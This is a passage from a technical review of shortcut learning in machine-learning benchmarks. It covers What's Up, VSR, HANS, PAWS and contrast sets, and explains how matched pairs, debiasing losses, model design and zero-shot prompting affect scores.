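For each photograph, a model chooses among four captions that differ only in the preposition. A model that always chose "on", which works well in Visual Genome, would be right for only a quarter of the photographs in a set that includes "on". None of the 18 models in the original experiments chose the right caption for more than 47.8% of the photographs. People chose the right caption for every photograph in a sample of 100.

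### Half the answers right and no pairs right

Matched examples allow a stricter score, which gives credit only if a model gets every example in a pair or set right. Suppose a photograph shows a mug on a table, and a model must judge whether each of two captions is true: "the mug is on the table" and "the mug is under the table". A model that ignores the preposition gives both captions the same answer, so it always gets exactly one right. It scores 50% per caption and 0% per pair. Random guessing also scores 50% per caption but gets 25% of the pairs right, so the pair score can distinguish guessing from ignoring the preposition, while ordinary accuracy can't.

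A pair catches a shortcut only if it varies what the shortcut ignores. Suppose a pair puts two captions, one with "on" and one with "under", to a single photograph of a mug on a table. A model that never used the photograph could still get both right by accepting "on" and rejecting "under", because mugs are usually on tables. A pair that catches this model has to keep the captions the same and change the photograph. The original pair score for What's Up does this by combining two photographs with opposite prepositions. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) reuses the photographs but pairs the questions instead, asking one true and one false question about each photograph.

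The table gives scores for the half of What's Up that includes tables and chairs. The first three rows show simple strategies. CLIP rates how well a caption fits an image, and BLIP-VQA is a model fine-tuned to answer questions about images.

| Strategy or model | Photographs (%) | Opposite pairs (%) | Sets of four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Always "left" | 25 | 0 | 0 |
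| Correct on "on" and "under", otherwise "left" | 75 | 50 | 0 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| BLIP-VQA | 57.8 | 44.2 | 1.9 |

CLIP did slightly better than guessing on single photographs but much worse than guessing on pairs, so it must usually have given both photographs in a pair the same caption or made some other systematic error. Kamath and colleagues found that some models chose the same one or two prepositions for every photograph. If BLIP-VQA's errors were independent, its accuracy of 57.8% on single photographs would give about 33% on pairs and 11% on sets. Its actual scores are higher on pairs and lower on sets, as in the third row. It could probably handle one kind of opposite, perhaps "on" and "under", but not the other.

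This test is now too easy for the best current models. *Lost in Space?* (2026) reports 99.5% for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, and 72.8% for the older GPT-4o. An error rate of 0.5% is about four photographs, so GPT-5 must have got at least about 200 of the 205 sets completely right. But in *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026), versions of CLIP fine-tuned on spatial relations still scored between 48.5% and 51.5% on choosing between left and right, where guessing gives 50%.

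Matched questions can still expose failures in stronger models if the task is harder. *Lost in Space?* also gave models two views of a room and asked how the camera had moved between them. Swapping the two images reverses the correct answer, but GPT-5 reversed its answer only 59.7% of the time. Random guessing would score 50% on this measure, which doesn't require either answer to be right.

What's Up is also small, with 205 object pairs, and its scores depend on the answer format. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) tested seven models on the "on" and "under" photographs and found that their average accuracy fell as the number of answer options rose from two to four.

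### One caption for two ordinary photographs

Rel3D and What's Up get their control from simple, staged scenes. VSR instead uses everyday photographs from COCO, a large labelled collection. An annotator saw two photographs that both contained, say, a cat and a laptop, and completed the sentence "The cat is ___ the laptop" with a relation from a fixed list that made the caption true of one photograph and false of the other. At least three more people judged each pairing of caption and photograph, and Liu and colleagues kept those on which at least two thirds agreed with the original label.

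The final dataset uses 66 relations, compared with nine in SpatialSense, including "touching", "facing" and "parallel to". Each caption starts with one true and one false example, so the label should be hard to predict from the words alone. The balance may not be exact, because the checks removed about 14% of the examples and could have left some captions with only one.

The two photographs can differ in every other way, including the background and where the objects appear. VSR therefore controls shortcuts in the caption much better than shortcuts in the image. Liu and colleagues tested four models, but none was a position-only baseline, so it is unclear how well a model could score using bounding boxes alone.

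People agreed with 95.4% of the labels in a sample of 500 from VSR. After fine-tuning on VSR, LXMERT scored 70.1%, ViLT scored 69.3%, and the other two models scored about 55%. All the fine-tuned models scored close to chance on relations that depend on which way an object faces.

VSR has a second version in which the training and test data share no kinds of object, so if dogs appear in the training data, none appear in the test data. LXMERT fell to 61.2% on it and ViLT to 63.0%. This version has less training data, but Liu and colleagues found that accuracy had nearly stopped rising as they added more, so data size probably explains little of the drop. SpatialSense's ordinary split can't measure how well a model handles new kinds of object, because the model may already have learned how a particular kind is usually placed.

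VSR handles the ambiguity of left and right by counting a caption as true if it holds in either the viewer's frame or the object's own. This gives each example a definite answer, but "the plant is to the left of the bench" and "the plant is to the right of the bench" can both be true of the same photograph. Of the 616 true captions about left or right, 84% are true only in the viewer's frame and 11% only in the object's. A model that always used the viewer's frame would get that 11% wrong.

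### Templates and hand edits

HANS tests natural language inference and targets three increasingly narrow versions of the word-overlap shortcut:

| Shortcut: accept the hypothesis if it is... | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
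| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it fails, then made 1,000 sentence pairs from each template by filling in different words. They had good reason to expect models to rely on these shortcuts, because in the training data for the inference dataset MNLI they counted 2,158 examples that support the broadest one and only 261 that contradict it.

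Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were nearly always right when the shortcut gave the correct answer. When it didn't, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. *UNMASK* (2026) reran the test and found the same pattern, with BERT scoring 84.6% on MNLI and 52.4% on HANS. Always answering "entailment" (that the hypothesis follows) would score 50% on HANS, so BERT's score there doesn't necessarily mean it was guessing at random. On the examples where the broadest shortcut fails, BERT scored 9.5%.

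Templates can locate an error more precisely than PAWS does. BERT was right on 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but on none of the pairs that swapped subject and object. McCoy and colleagues also chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any role a template gives them. They excluded pairs such as "the student read the book" and "the book read the student", which a model could reject because the second sentence is absurd. The word-swapping program for PAWS favours fluent sentences but does not separately check that they make sense.

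The drawback is limited variety, as HANS contains only 30 patterns. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on similar examples but left out some of the templates. It then scored 0% on one of the missing types, in which a passive premise does entail the hypothesis. The passive examples left in the training data were non-entailments, so BERT had probably learned to label passives as non-entailments. High scores after this kind of training may therefore reflect familiarity with the templates. The sentences can also be tricky for people. Crowd workers scored 76% and linguists 97%, but the crowd workers did about equally well on both labels, so they weren't following the same shortcut as the models.

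Contrast sets stay closer to ordinary data. Experts make small changes to existing test examples, usually so that the correct label changes. In NLVR2, the task is to judge whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. An expert might change "two dogs" to "three dogs" in the sentence, or replace one of the photographs. Gardner and colleagues made such edits for ten datasets, and for most of those datasets an edit took one to three minutes.

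The experts kept models out of the process to avoid the bias of adversarial selection. They believed that even watching a model's answers while editing introduces this bias. They also didn't need to target one shortcut, as PAWS does with word overlap. They could vary whatever they thought the original task was meant to test, from the order of events in a history passage to the tone of a film review.

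Gardner and colleagues call the stricter score "contrast consistency". It is the share of sets in which the model gets the original example and all its edits right. On NLVR2, the LXMERT model scored 76.4% on the original test, 61.1% on the edited examples and 30.1% on consistency. A consistency score this low is to be expected, because a set contains about three examples on average, including the original, and independent errors at these rates would give roughly 27%. Larger sets are harder to get completely right, so consistency scores from datasets with different set sizes aren't directly comparable.

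The results for film reviews from IMDb say more about how a model fails, because each set has just two reviews, one positive and one negative. BERT scored 93.8% on the original test, 84.2% on the edited reviews and 77.8% on consistency. It was therefore wrong on about 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edits, or 22.0% in total, and it failed 22.2% of the pairs. These figures leave almost no room for pairs in which both answers were wrong. When BERT failed, it nearly always gave both reviews the same label, as a model that missed the edit would. (The 93.8% comes from the whole IMDb test set, so the calculation is approximate.)

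The edited examples weren't much harder for people than the originals on three of the four datasets that Gardner and colleagues checked. The exception was Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset, where human scores fell from 95.2 to 88.4, but the model's score fell more than twice as much, from 70.5 to 55.4. The bigger limitation is that experts can test only the changes they think of. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a contrast set can reveal a problem but can't confirm that a model that passes has learned the task.

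### Sixteen right answers

Humanity's First Exam goes back to using models to select questions. Its questions cover 20 basic skills, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They then wrote variants with different names, wording or layouts, and filtered these the same way with seven models. They also removed questions that fewer than three out of four people had solved, along with their variants. After further checks, 136 families of four questions remained.

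Each model answers every question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four attempts drawn from them are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This gives 1 if all six answers are right, but only 5/15, or one third, if five are. A family's score is the product of these values for its four questions, which makes it the chance of 16 right answers out of 16. One mistake in a family's 24 answers is therefore enough to cut its score to a third.

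The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but their family scores averaged 85.8%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on families. If its errors were independent across the 16 answers in a family, its family score would be about 0.978¹⁶, or 70%. Its actual score was higher, so its errors must have been concentrated in a few questions that it kept getting wrong. Requiring four right answers to the same question lowered its score only to 97.5%, which means most of the drop came from requiring it to get all four variants right.

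SpatialSense and PAWS score each example separately, so they can't show whether a model would give the same answer again or cope with a slightly different version. But Humanity's First Exam provides weaker evidence about shortcuts than they do, because it doesn't target a particular one. Kelly and colleagues used another model to classify the wrong answers and attributed 73% to errors of visual perception. They attributed only 8% to a mistake that looks much more like a shortcut, answering the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the one in the question.

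The choice of models for the filter may also have affected the ranking. Of the seven, three were Google's, three were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's, and OpenAI's newer models then took three of the top four places. Phang and colleagues' experiments on adversarial filtering suggest that it puts the filtering models at a disadvantage. The effect is probably smaller here, since none of the seven was among the 18 models in the main results, but newer models from the same company may share some of the filtering models' weaknesses.

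There is also no human result to compare with the 85.8% on the stricter score, because Kelly and colleagues didn't test people on the variants or ask them to repeat a question. On the original questions, people working without tools and with one attempt each answered 90.8% correctly, which is below the top models' single-attempt scores.

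## What makes models better at these tests?

The surest way to raise a PAWS score is to train on PAWS pairs, but this requires identifying the shortcut and building thousands of examples that break it. To reduce this work, researchers have tried more pre-training, training methods that reward a model less for using the shortcut, and model designs better suited to the task. Large language models can also now attempt such tests without task-specific training.

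### 727 counterexamples against 247

Pre-training exposes a model to far more varied sentences than QQP or MNLI contains, so it might make the model rely less on shortcuts. Tu and colleagues tested this with two sizes of BERT and two of RoBERTa, which has the same design but was pre-trained on ten times as much text. They also trained a BERT with no pre-training. They fine-tuned each model on MNLI and tested it on HANS, and separately fine-tuned it on QQP and tested it on PAWS-QQP. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, in per cent.

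| Model | Pre-training text | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pre-training | none | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

On HANS, accuracy rises from chance to 77.1% with more pre-training text and larger models. Accuracy does not rise similarly on PAWS-QQP, where all five scores lie between 36% and 43%. Differences of that size mean little, since a model can gain as much just by answering "not a paraphrase" somewhat more often.

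Tu and colleagues attribute the contrast to counterexamples, the few training examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. They count 727 pairs in MNLI in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise but the hypothesis doesn't follow. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261, presumably using a stricter criterion.) QQP has only 247 counterexamples, and because PAWS sentences are varied, a model probably needs more counterexamples to learn the pattern.

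To check that the pre-trained models were learning from these examples, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailment pairs from MNLI, starting with those that had the highest word overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more. After they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pre-trained models did little better than guessing, like the models with no pre-training. Removing the same number of examples at random had no such effect. That 6.4% is about 25,000 of MNLI's 393,000 examples, far more than the 727 with complete overlap, so the models had apparently also been learning from pairs with high but incomplete overlap.

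The length of fine-tuning matters for the same reason. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI and QQP data stopped rising after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS and PAWS-QQP kept rising until about the tenth. On MNLI, the training loss for the counterexamples took more than 15 passes to approach zero. A likely explanation is that an example's influence on training depends on how wrong the model is about it. At first the ordinary examples dominate because there are so many of them. Once the model classifies most of them confidently, the counterexamples make up more of the remaining error. A developer who stops training when held-out accuracy levels off may therefore miss later gains on tests like HANS and PAWS-QQP.

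### A gain that depends on 228 pairs

Tu and colleagues also trained models on several tasks at once. For paraphrases, they combined QQP with MNLI, SNLI and HANS, which added about 970,000 examples. All the tasks shared one pre-trained model, with a separate final layer for each dataset. BERT-base's accuracy on PAWS-QQP rose from 36.1% to 45.9%, and RoBERTa-base's from 42.6% to 51.7%. Accuracy on QQP also rose slightly.

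HANS seems the obvious reason, since it targets word overlap too. But BERT still scored 45.3% when the researchers left HANS out, and leaving out MNLI did more damage (42.3%). They then put all the extra datasets back and removed counterexamples instead:

| Removed from the combined training data | BERT on PAWS-QQP (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9 |
| 228 counterexamples from QQP | 38.2 |
| 228 random pairs from QQP | 44.3 |
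| 727 counterexamples from MNLI | 44.3 |
| 727 random pairs from MNLI | 45.0 |

Removing 228 counterexamples from QQP, about 0.06% of the dataset, eliminates most of the gain. Removing those in MNLI, which has a different task, has little effect. Presumably the extra tasks help the model learn more about how sentence structure affects meaning, and QQP's counterexamples teach it to use that knowledge when judging paraphrases.

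The results on HANS fit this account. With SNLI, QQP and PAWS as the extra data, BERT's score rose from 75.8% to 89.5% on HANS's broadest category, where the hypothesis merely reuses words from the premise. Its score rose by less than three points on each of the other two. The broadest category also accounts for 85% of MNLI's 727 counterexamples.

How much BERT learned about word order is less clear, because 45.9% is still far below the 71.8% it would get by always answering "not a paraphrase". PAWS-Wiki is a better check. If 44.2% of its test pairs are paraphrases, as in the full dataset, any program that ignores the sentences should score between 44.2% and 55.8% on average. The extra tasks raised BERT from 46.9% to 52.0%, still inside that range. They raised RoBERTa from 49.6% to 57.7%, slightly above it, so RoBERTa at least must have learned something about which pairs are paraphrases.

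Tu and colleagues conclude that neither pre-training nor extra tasks let a model extrapolate to patterns missing from its training data. Their experiments support this well for HANS. The evidence is weaker for PAWS because they removed QQP's counterexamples only when training with extra tasks. All of the evidence comes from models from 2018 and 2019.

### Taking credit away from the shortcut

If a few hundred counterexamples matter so much, it makes sense to give them more weight. Debiasing methods do this with a second model, called the bias model here, which is deliberately limited so that it can do little except follow the shortcut. For QQP, its only inputs might be measures of word overlap. The main model learns little beyond the shortcut from training examples that the bias model gets right with confidence, while those it gets wrong with confidence are probably counterexamples.

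Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, compare three such methods. Let p(c) be the probability that the main model gives to the correct label c, and b(c) the probability that the bias model gives to it. Ordinary training minimises −log p(c). Example reweighting multiplies this by a weight that shrinks as the bias model does better:

L = −(1 − b(c)) · log p(c)

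Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label k, rescales the products to add up to 1, and applies the ordinary loss to the result:

L = −log [ p(c)·b(c) / Σₖ p(k)·b(k) ]

Training adjusts only the main model. At test time, the researchers discard the bias model and use the main model alone.

For example, QQP has about 1,000 pairs with identical words, of which about 800 are paraphrases and 200 are not. If the bias model gives "paraphrase" a probability of 0.8 for all of them, reweighting gives each paraphrase a weight of 0.2 and each non-paraphrase a weight of 0.8, so each group has a total weight of 160. A main model that ignores word order then no longer gains anything by preferring "paraphrase" for these pairs.

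Product of experts achieves the same result in a different way. The combined prediction fits the data best at 0.8, and the bias model already predicts 0.8, so a main model that ignores word order does best by predicting 0.5. If it also predicted 0.8, the combined probability would be 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94, which would increase the loss because a fifth of the pairs in this group are non-paraphrases.

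In both cases the shortcut no longer helps, but the methods add no new examples, so the main model still has to learn the effect of word order from the same few hundred pairs.

The third method, confidence regularisation, first trains an ordinary copy of the model. It then makes the copy's probabilities less extreme for examples that the bias model gets right, and trains the main model to match the adjusted probabilities. Every example is still used in training, so this should harm ordinary accuracy less.

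All three methods normally require someone to know the shortcut and build a bias model for it. Utama and colleagues propose removing this requirement by using the fact that models learn shortcuts quickly. They added an artificial code to 30% of MNLI's training examples and made it match the correct label in most of them. Early in training, BERT was right on almost every example where the code matched the label and wrong on almost every example where it didn't. A copy of BERT trained on very little data should therefore behave much like a bias model. For QQP, they trained this copy on 500 examples for four passes.

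### More right answers of one kind, fewer of the other

Utama and colleagues found that reweighting with the small-sample bias model raised BERT's F1 score for PAWS non-paraphrases from 17.6 to 69.9. The F1 score for a label is the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of pairs given that label that are labeled correctly) and recall (the fraction of pairs that should have the label that receive it).

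F1 scores are hard to compare when a model can change how often it gives each answer. But with two labels, the two F1 scores are enough to work out overall accuracy. If F and G are the two scores as fractions, the error rate e is

e = 1 / (1 + F/(2(1 − F)) + G/(2(1 − G)))

and the share of all pairs that are correctly labelled paraphrases is e·F/(2(1 − F)). Dividing this by the share of pairs that are paraphrases gives accuracy on paraphrases. With the 31.3% of PAWS-QQP as a whole, ordinary BERT comes out at 96% on paraphrases and 9.8% on non-paraphrases, almost exactly the figures that the same researchers report in *Mind the Trade-off*. The conversion therefore seems sound, although it is approximate because the published scores are averages over five runs.

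| Method | Bias model | F1, paraphrases | F1, non-paraphrases | Estimated accuracy, paraphrases (%) | Estimated accuracy, non-paraphrases (%) | Mean of the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 48.7 | 17.6 | 96 | 10 | 53 |
| Reweighting | word overlap | 49.7 | 51.2 | 78 | 38 | 58 |
| Reweighting | small sample | 43.7 | 69.9 | 49 | 66 | 57 |
| Product of experts | word overlap | 50.3 | 61.2 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
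| Product of experts | small sample | 44.1 | 69.4 | 50 | 65 | 58 |
| Confidence regularisation | word overlap | 49.0 | 30.9 | 90 | 19 | 55 |
| Confidence regularisation | small sample | 49.2 | 33.1 | 89 | 21 | 55 |

Any program that ignores the sentences would score 50% in the last column, however often it answers "paraphrase". Ordinary BERT scores 53%, and the best debiasing method reaches only 60%. Most of the change on non-paraphrases comes from the models answering "not a paraphrase" more often, which also makes them get many more paraphrases wrong. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would score 81 on the non-paraphrase F1, higher than any method in the table.

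This also changes the comparison between bias models. Utama and colleagues say the 52-point rise in F1 suggests that their small-sample model can work even better than one built by hand. On the mean of the two accuracies, the hand-built model is slightly ahead for both reweighting and product of experts. The small-sample model is still useful because it does nearly as well without anyone having to identify the shortcut.

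The gains on PAWS come with lower scores on QQP. By the same conversion, ordinary BERT's accuracy on QQP is about 91%, compared with 89% for product of experts with the overlap model and 84% for the small-sample version. Some loss is expected, because word overlap is real evidence that two ordinary questions match, and the main model has learned to give it less weight. Confidence regularisation lowers QQP scores less (using the overlap model, it reduces F1 for non-paraphrases only from 92.9 to 91.3), but it also helps least on PAWS.

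Utama and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost accuracy by weakening the bias model during training. They raised its probabilities to a power α and rescaled them, with α falling steadily from 1 to 0.8. QQP accuracy for product of experts rose from about 84% to 86%, while F1 for PAWS non-paraphrases dropped from 69.4 to 59.8. In a separate test with reweighting, they let α fall to 0, which restores ordinary training. Performance on PAWS returned to roughly its original level, so BERT could still pick up the shortcut late in training.

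Debiasing helps models learn a little more from the counterexamples in QQP. Adding more counterexamples to the training data, in the form of PAWS pairs, helped BERT much more and did not hurt its performance on QQP.

### From box coordinates to pixels

SpatialSense's training data already contain thousands of relations chosen to be hard to guess, yet DRNet only matched a baseline that never received the photographs. One possible reason is that the models tested were badly designed for the task.

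*Visual Relationship Detection with Visual-Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Representations* (Chiou, Zimmermann and Feng, 2021) tests RVL-BERT, a model pre-trained on text and 3.3 million captioned images. RVL-BERT scored 72.3% on SpatialSense, compared with 71.3% for DRNet and 71.1% for the combined blind baseline. The paper also lists a score of 72.7% for DSRR, a model that uses a separate program to estimate depth.

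RVL-BERT's lead over the blind baseline is about 43 relations out of 3,622. By the method used earlier for DRNet, that lead would reach two standard deviations only if the two models gave different answers on no more than about 470 relations, and they probably differed on more. Chiou and colleagues report that the model scored 55.4% without pre-training, box coordinates or a component that directs attention to the two objects. Pre-training raised this to 61.8%, barely above the 60.1% of a model given only the object names. Box coordinates then added 9.8 points, and the attention component added 0.7. Most of the improvement therefore came from box coordinates, which the blind baseline also uses.

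Wen and colleagues changed both the data and the model. Their dataset, SpatialSense+, contains 7,254 relations from SpatialSense, relabelled using written definitions. "In" now requires that one object at least partly enclose the other, so "boy in snow" is false. "On" requires contact from above, so something attached to the side of an object doesn't count. Annotators skipped cases where a definition gave no clear answer, such as "behind" for two objects in very different directions.

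Their model, RelatiViT, is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and lets each patch draw information from every other patch. DRNet and similar models use a convolutional network to describe the image, then extract the parts of that description that cover the two objects and pass them to a small classifier. RelatiViT instead receives the whole photograph, a copy with everything except the first object blanked out, and a copy with everything except the second blanked out. All the patches enter the network together, so information about the two objects and their surroundings can combine at every layer. RelatiViT receives no object names or box coordinates, but the blanked-out copies show where the objects are.

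The table gives accuracy averaged over predicates and over five training runs, in per cent.

| Model | SpatialSense+ | Rel3D |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes only | 77.6 | 74.4 |
| DRNet | 77.0 | 72.6 |
| RegionViT | 76.2 | 72.4 |
| CrossAttnViT | 73.4 | 76.6 |
| RelatiViT | 80.0 | 80.1 |

Wen and colleagues describe RelatiViT as the first model to convincingly beat simple baselines on spatial relations in real scenes. It beats the box-only model by 2.5 points on SpatialSense+ and 5.7 on Rel3D. Scores varied by less than a point between training runs, so chance differences between runs can't explain either margin. The choice of test examples is a bigger concern for SpatialSense+, which has only 1,100 test relations. RelatiViT's lead there is about 27 relations, which would be two standard deviations only if the two models disagreed on about 185 relations or fewer. The Rel3D result is much more secure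 because the margin is wider and the test set is over four times as large, but Rel3D's scenes are artificial.

The scores for individual predicates make the SpatialSense+ result more believable. RelatiViT gained 8.8 points over the box-only model on "in front of", 6.8 on "behind" and 4.4 on "in". It gained less than a point on "to the left of" and nothing on "to the right of". Boxes are nearly sufficient for those two predicates because left and right are always defined from the viewer's perspective. We would expect this pattern from a model that judges depth from the pixels. RelatiViT also changed its answers much more often than DRNet in the image-swapping test described earlier.

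Two other results suggest that RelatiViT's design matters, not just the vision transformer. RegionViT and CrossAttnViT use the same pre-trained transformer but combine information about the objects in separate, later steps, and both scored below the box-only model on SpatialSense+. When Wen and colleagues stopped the patches in RelatiViT's two object copies from using information from each other, its accuracy on SpatialSense+ fell to 76.4%, and it fell to 74.0% when they also cut off the full image. Pre-training matters too. They compared several ways of pre-training the transformer, and most methods that learn from unlabelled images did better than starting from scratch.

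RelatiViT's 80.0% on SpatialSense+ is not comparable with RVL-BERT's 72.3% on SpatialSense, because the labels differ. The box-only model scores 77.6% on SpatialSense+, almost nine points more than on SpatialSense. The clearer definitions in SpatialSense+ removed some of the ambiguity, but they also made position a better guide to the answer.

### What counts as a paraphrase?

In zero-shot testing, a large language model answers a question about each PAWS sentence pair without any training on paraphrase data. This avoids QQP's shortcut, but the score depends on how the model interprets the question.

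*PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024) tested Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on the PAWS-X pairs. It used three wordings of the question, each with and without four labelled PAWS pairs in the prompt.

| Are the sentences... | Accuracy, no examples (%) | Accuracy, four examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "paraphrases"? | 55.3 | 61.0 |
| "semantically equivalent"? | 59.3 | 65.9 |
| "expressing the same content"? | 61.9 | 66.8 |

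The first wording scored slightly below the 56% that always answering "no" would get. XLM-R, a much smaller model, scored 84.8% after fine-tuning on PAWS's English training pairs, so between these two models, training on PAWS pairs mattered far more than size.

Part of the difference in results between the wordings comes from how readily Llama answers "yes". When Michail and colleagues had Llama label PAWS-Wiki's training pairs, it called 79% of them paraphrases with the first wording and 56% with the third, while the true share is 44%. If it said "yes" at the same rates on PAWS-X, it was right on about 89% of the paraphrases and 29% of the other pairs with the first wording, and on about 70% and 55% with the third. The average of the two accuracies rises only from 59% to 63%, so the better prompt mostly corrected Llama's tendency to say "yes" too often and did less to improve its ability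 to tell the pairs apart.

Everyday usage may explain some of that tendency. One PAWS pair matches the statement that in 1923 there were 568 "wz.1902" guns in the Polish inventory with the statement that 568 Polish guns were in the inventory of wz. 1902. PAWS labels the pair a non-paraphrase, but Llama classified it as a paraphrase with all three wordings. Michail and colleagues suspect that the label is wrong, since "wz.1902" is a type of gun. Read literally, though, the second sentence makes wz. 1902 the owner of the inventory, which is the kind of change PAWS tests for. A charitable reader would assume that the writer had garbled the sentence and would treat the pair as a paraphrase, which is an error under the PAWS label.

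Other small models do similarly. *Evaluating Compact LLMs for Zero-Shot Iberian Language Tasks on End-User Devices* (2025) gives results for versions of PAWS in languages of Spain. Mistral-7B, which has about seven billion parameters, had the best average accuracy, at 68.3%. A newer Mistral model with 24 billion parameters did better in Catalan (70.6%) and Galician (67.8%), but not on average.

These models are all far behind the best models of late 2026, which would probably score much higher, judging by their results on Humanity's First Exam.

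### Answers a model may have memorised

A high score from such a model could also come from contamination, where the model has memorised the PAWS labels and can score well without using word order. PAWS-Wiki and its labels have been public since 2019, and language models learn from huge collections of web text. Michail and colleagues warn that benchmark data in general may have leaked into training data. Contamination differs from an ordinary shortcut because the model recalls the answers instead of applying a rule.

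Llama's scores near 60% make heavy memorisation unlikely in its case. For a model that scored 95%, the score alone couldn't settle the matter.

One way to look for memorisation is to reword the test. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) did this with ARC, a public set of multiple-choice science questions, and two models with about seven billion parameters. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points on the reworded questions. This is at most a hint of contamination, because less clear wording could cause the same drop as memorisation, and some answers changed from wrong to right.

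Rewording also works poorly for PAWS because a pair's difficulty depends on its exact words. Replacing half the words in one sentence would stop the pair from testing the overlap shortcut. A better check would be to run the original word-swapping program on sentences written after the model's training ended, have people label the new pairs, and compare the scores. The procedure is public, so most of the work would be labelling.

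### From one billion parameters to 72 billion

Early general-purpose models did badly on spatial relations too. Wen and colleagues gave four of them the SpatialSense+ definitions, the photograph and the box coordinates. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 68.3%, and the others scored between 50.0% and 59.2%. The small model that had only the boxes scored 77.6%, but unlike these four, it had trained on more than 5,000 relations from the same dataset.

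Later tests use harder questions. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,400 questions on relative position, depth, orientation, size, navigation and 3D shape in cluttered real-world images, which have 21 objects on average. With four options, the best model, InternVL3.5-72B, scored 54.9%, while people scored 87.6%. Without options, the best model, GPT-5-mini, scored 40.9%, and people scored 64.9%. The lower human score without options suggests that some of the open-ended questions are hard to answer in the way the key expects.

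Larger InternVL3.5 models scored higher. The versions with one, two and four billion parameters scored 31.6%, 33.7% and 43.3%, and the one with 72 billion scored 54.9%. Guessing would give 25%.

Size made much less difference in *MultihopSpatial* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026), whose 4,500 questions combine up to three steps, such as finding the cups on one side of the viewer and then choosing the farthest. Increasing the size of Qwen3-VL from four billion parameters to 235 billion raised accuracy only from 37.8% to 41.3%. Letting a model reason at length before answering sometimes helped far more. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 19.3% without extended reasoning and 57.9% with it. The lower score is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model must have been either making a systematic error, perhaps about whose viewpoint to use, or failing to answer in the required format. The best of the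 37 models, Google's Gemini-3-Pro, scored 64.7%.

The models tested here date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show what the best models can do now. Spatial tests can become easy quickly, as What's Up did between 2023 and 2025.

MultihopSpatial also has a stricter score, which requires the model to draw a box around the object it has chosen. An answer counts only if it is right and the area shared by the model's box and the correct box is at least half the area they cover together. Gemini-3-Pro fell from 64.7% to 40.6% on this measure, and GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning fell from 57.9% to 11.5%. Lee and colleagues take such drops as a sign that models often pick the right answer without locating the object. That may be true of some answers, but drawing accurate boxes is also a separate skill. Qwen3-VL-32B, which draws boxes well, fell only from 40.9% to 33.4%, although it answered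 fewer questions correctly than GPT-5.2.

The same idea can be used in training. Lee and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 6,791 further questions using reinforcement learning, which favours answers that earn a higher reward. An answer earned one point for the right format, one for the right choice, and up to one more for how well the box matched. A correct guess with a box in entirely the wrong place earned less than 2.5 points out of 3, so the model could earn more by also locating the object. Lee and colleagues report that this training improved the model's spatial reasoning.

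## Do gains on one shortcut-breaking test carry over to other shifts?

Training on PAWS pairs raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS-QQP from 33.5% to 85.0%. If BERT learned to use word order, it should also improve on other data where word order matters, but if it learned only the patterns produced by one word-swapping program, it should improve only on PAWS. Researchers can distinguish these cases by training a model for one shift and testing it on another.

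Gains usually carry over in part when the shortcut stays the same and the subject changes. For PAWS, about half of the possible gain carries over between Quora and Wikipedia. Training on spatial questions also helps on outside spatial benchmarks, but on the larger benchmarks the gains are only a fifth to a third as big as on held-out questions from the training source. When the shortcut changes, results range from large gains to large losses, but only a few experiments have tested this.

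### From Quora to Wikipedia

Zhang and colleagues trained DIIN, the small network that nearly matched BERT on PAWS, on different mixtures of data. The table gives its AUC, the ranking measure described earlier. Random ranking would score about 28% on PAWS-QQP and 44% on PAWS-Wiki.

| Training data | QQP (%) | PAWS-QQP (%) | PAWS-Wiki (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 95.2 | 32.4 | 46.0 |
| QQP + PAWS-QQP | 95.3 | 77.8 | 70.5 |
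| QQP + PAWS-Wiki | 95.3 | 58.5 | 92.9 |
| QQP + PAWS-Wiki + extra swapped Wikipedia pairs | 95.3 | 70.6 | 93.5 |
| QQP + PAWS-QQP + PAWS-Wiki | 95.1 | 87.0 | 93.4 |
| All of the above | 95.3 | 89.9 | 93.8 |

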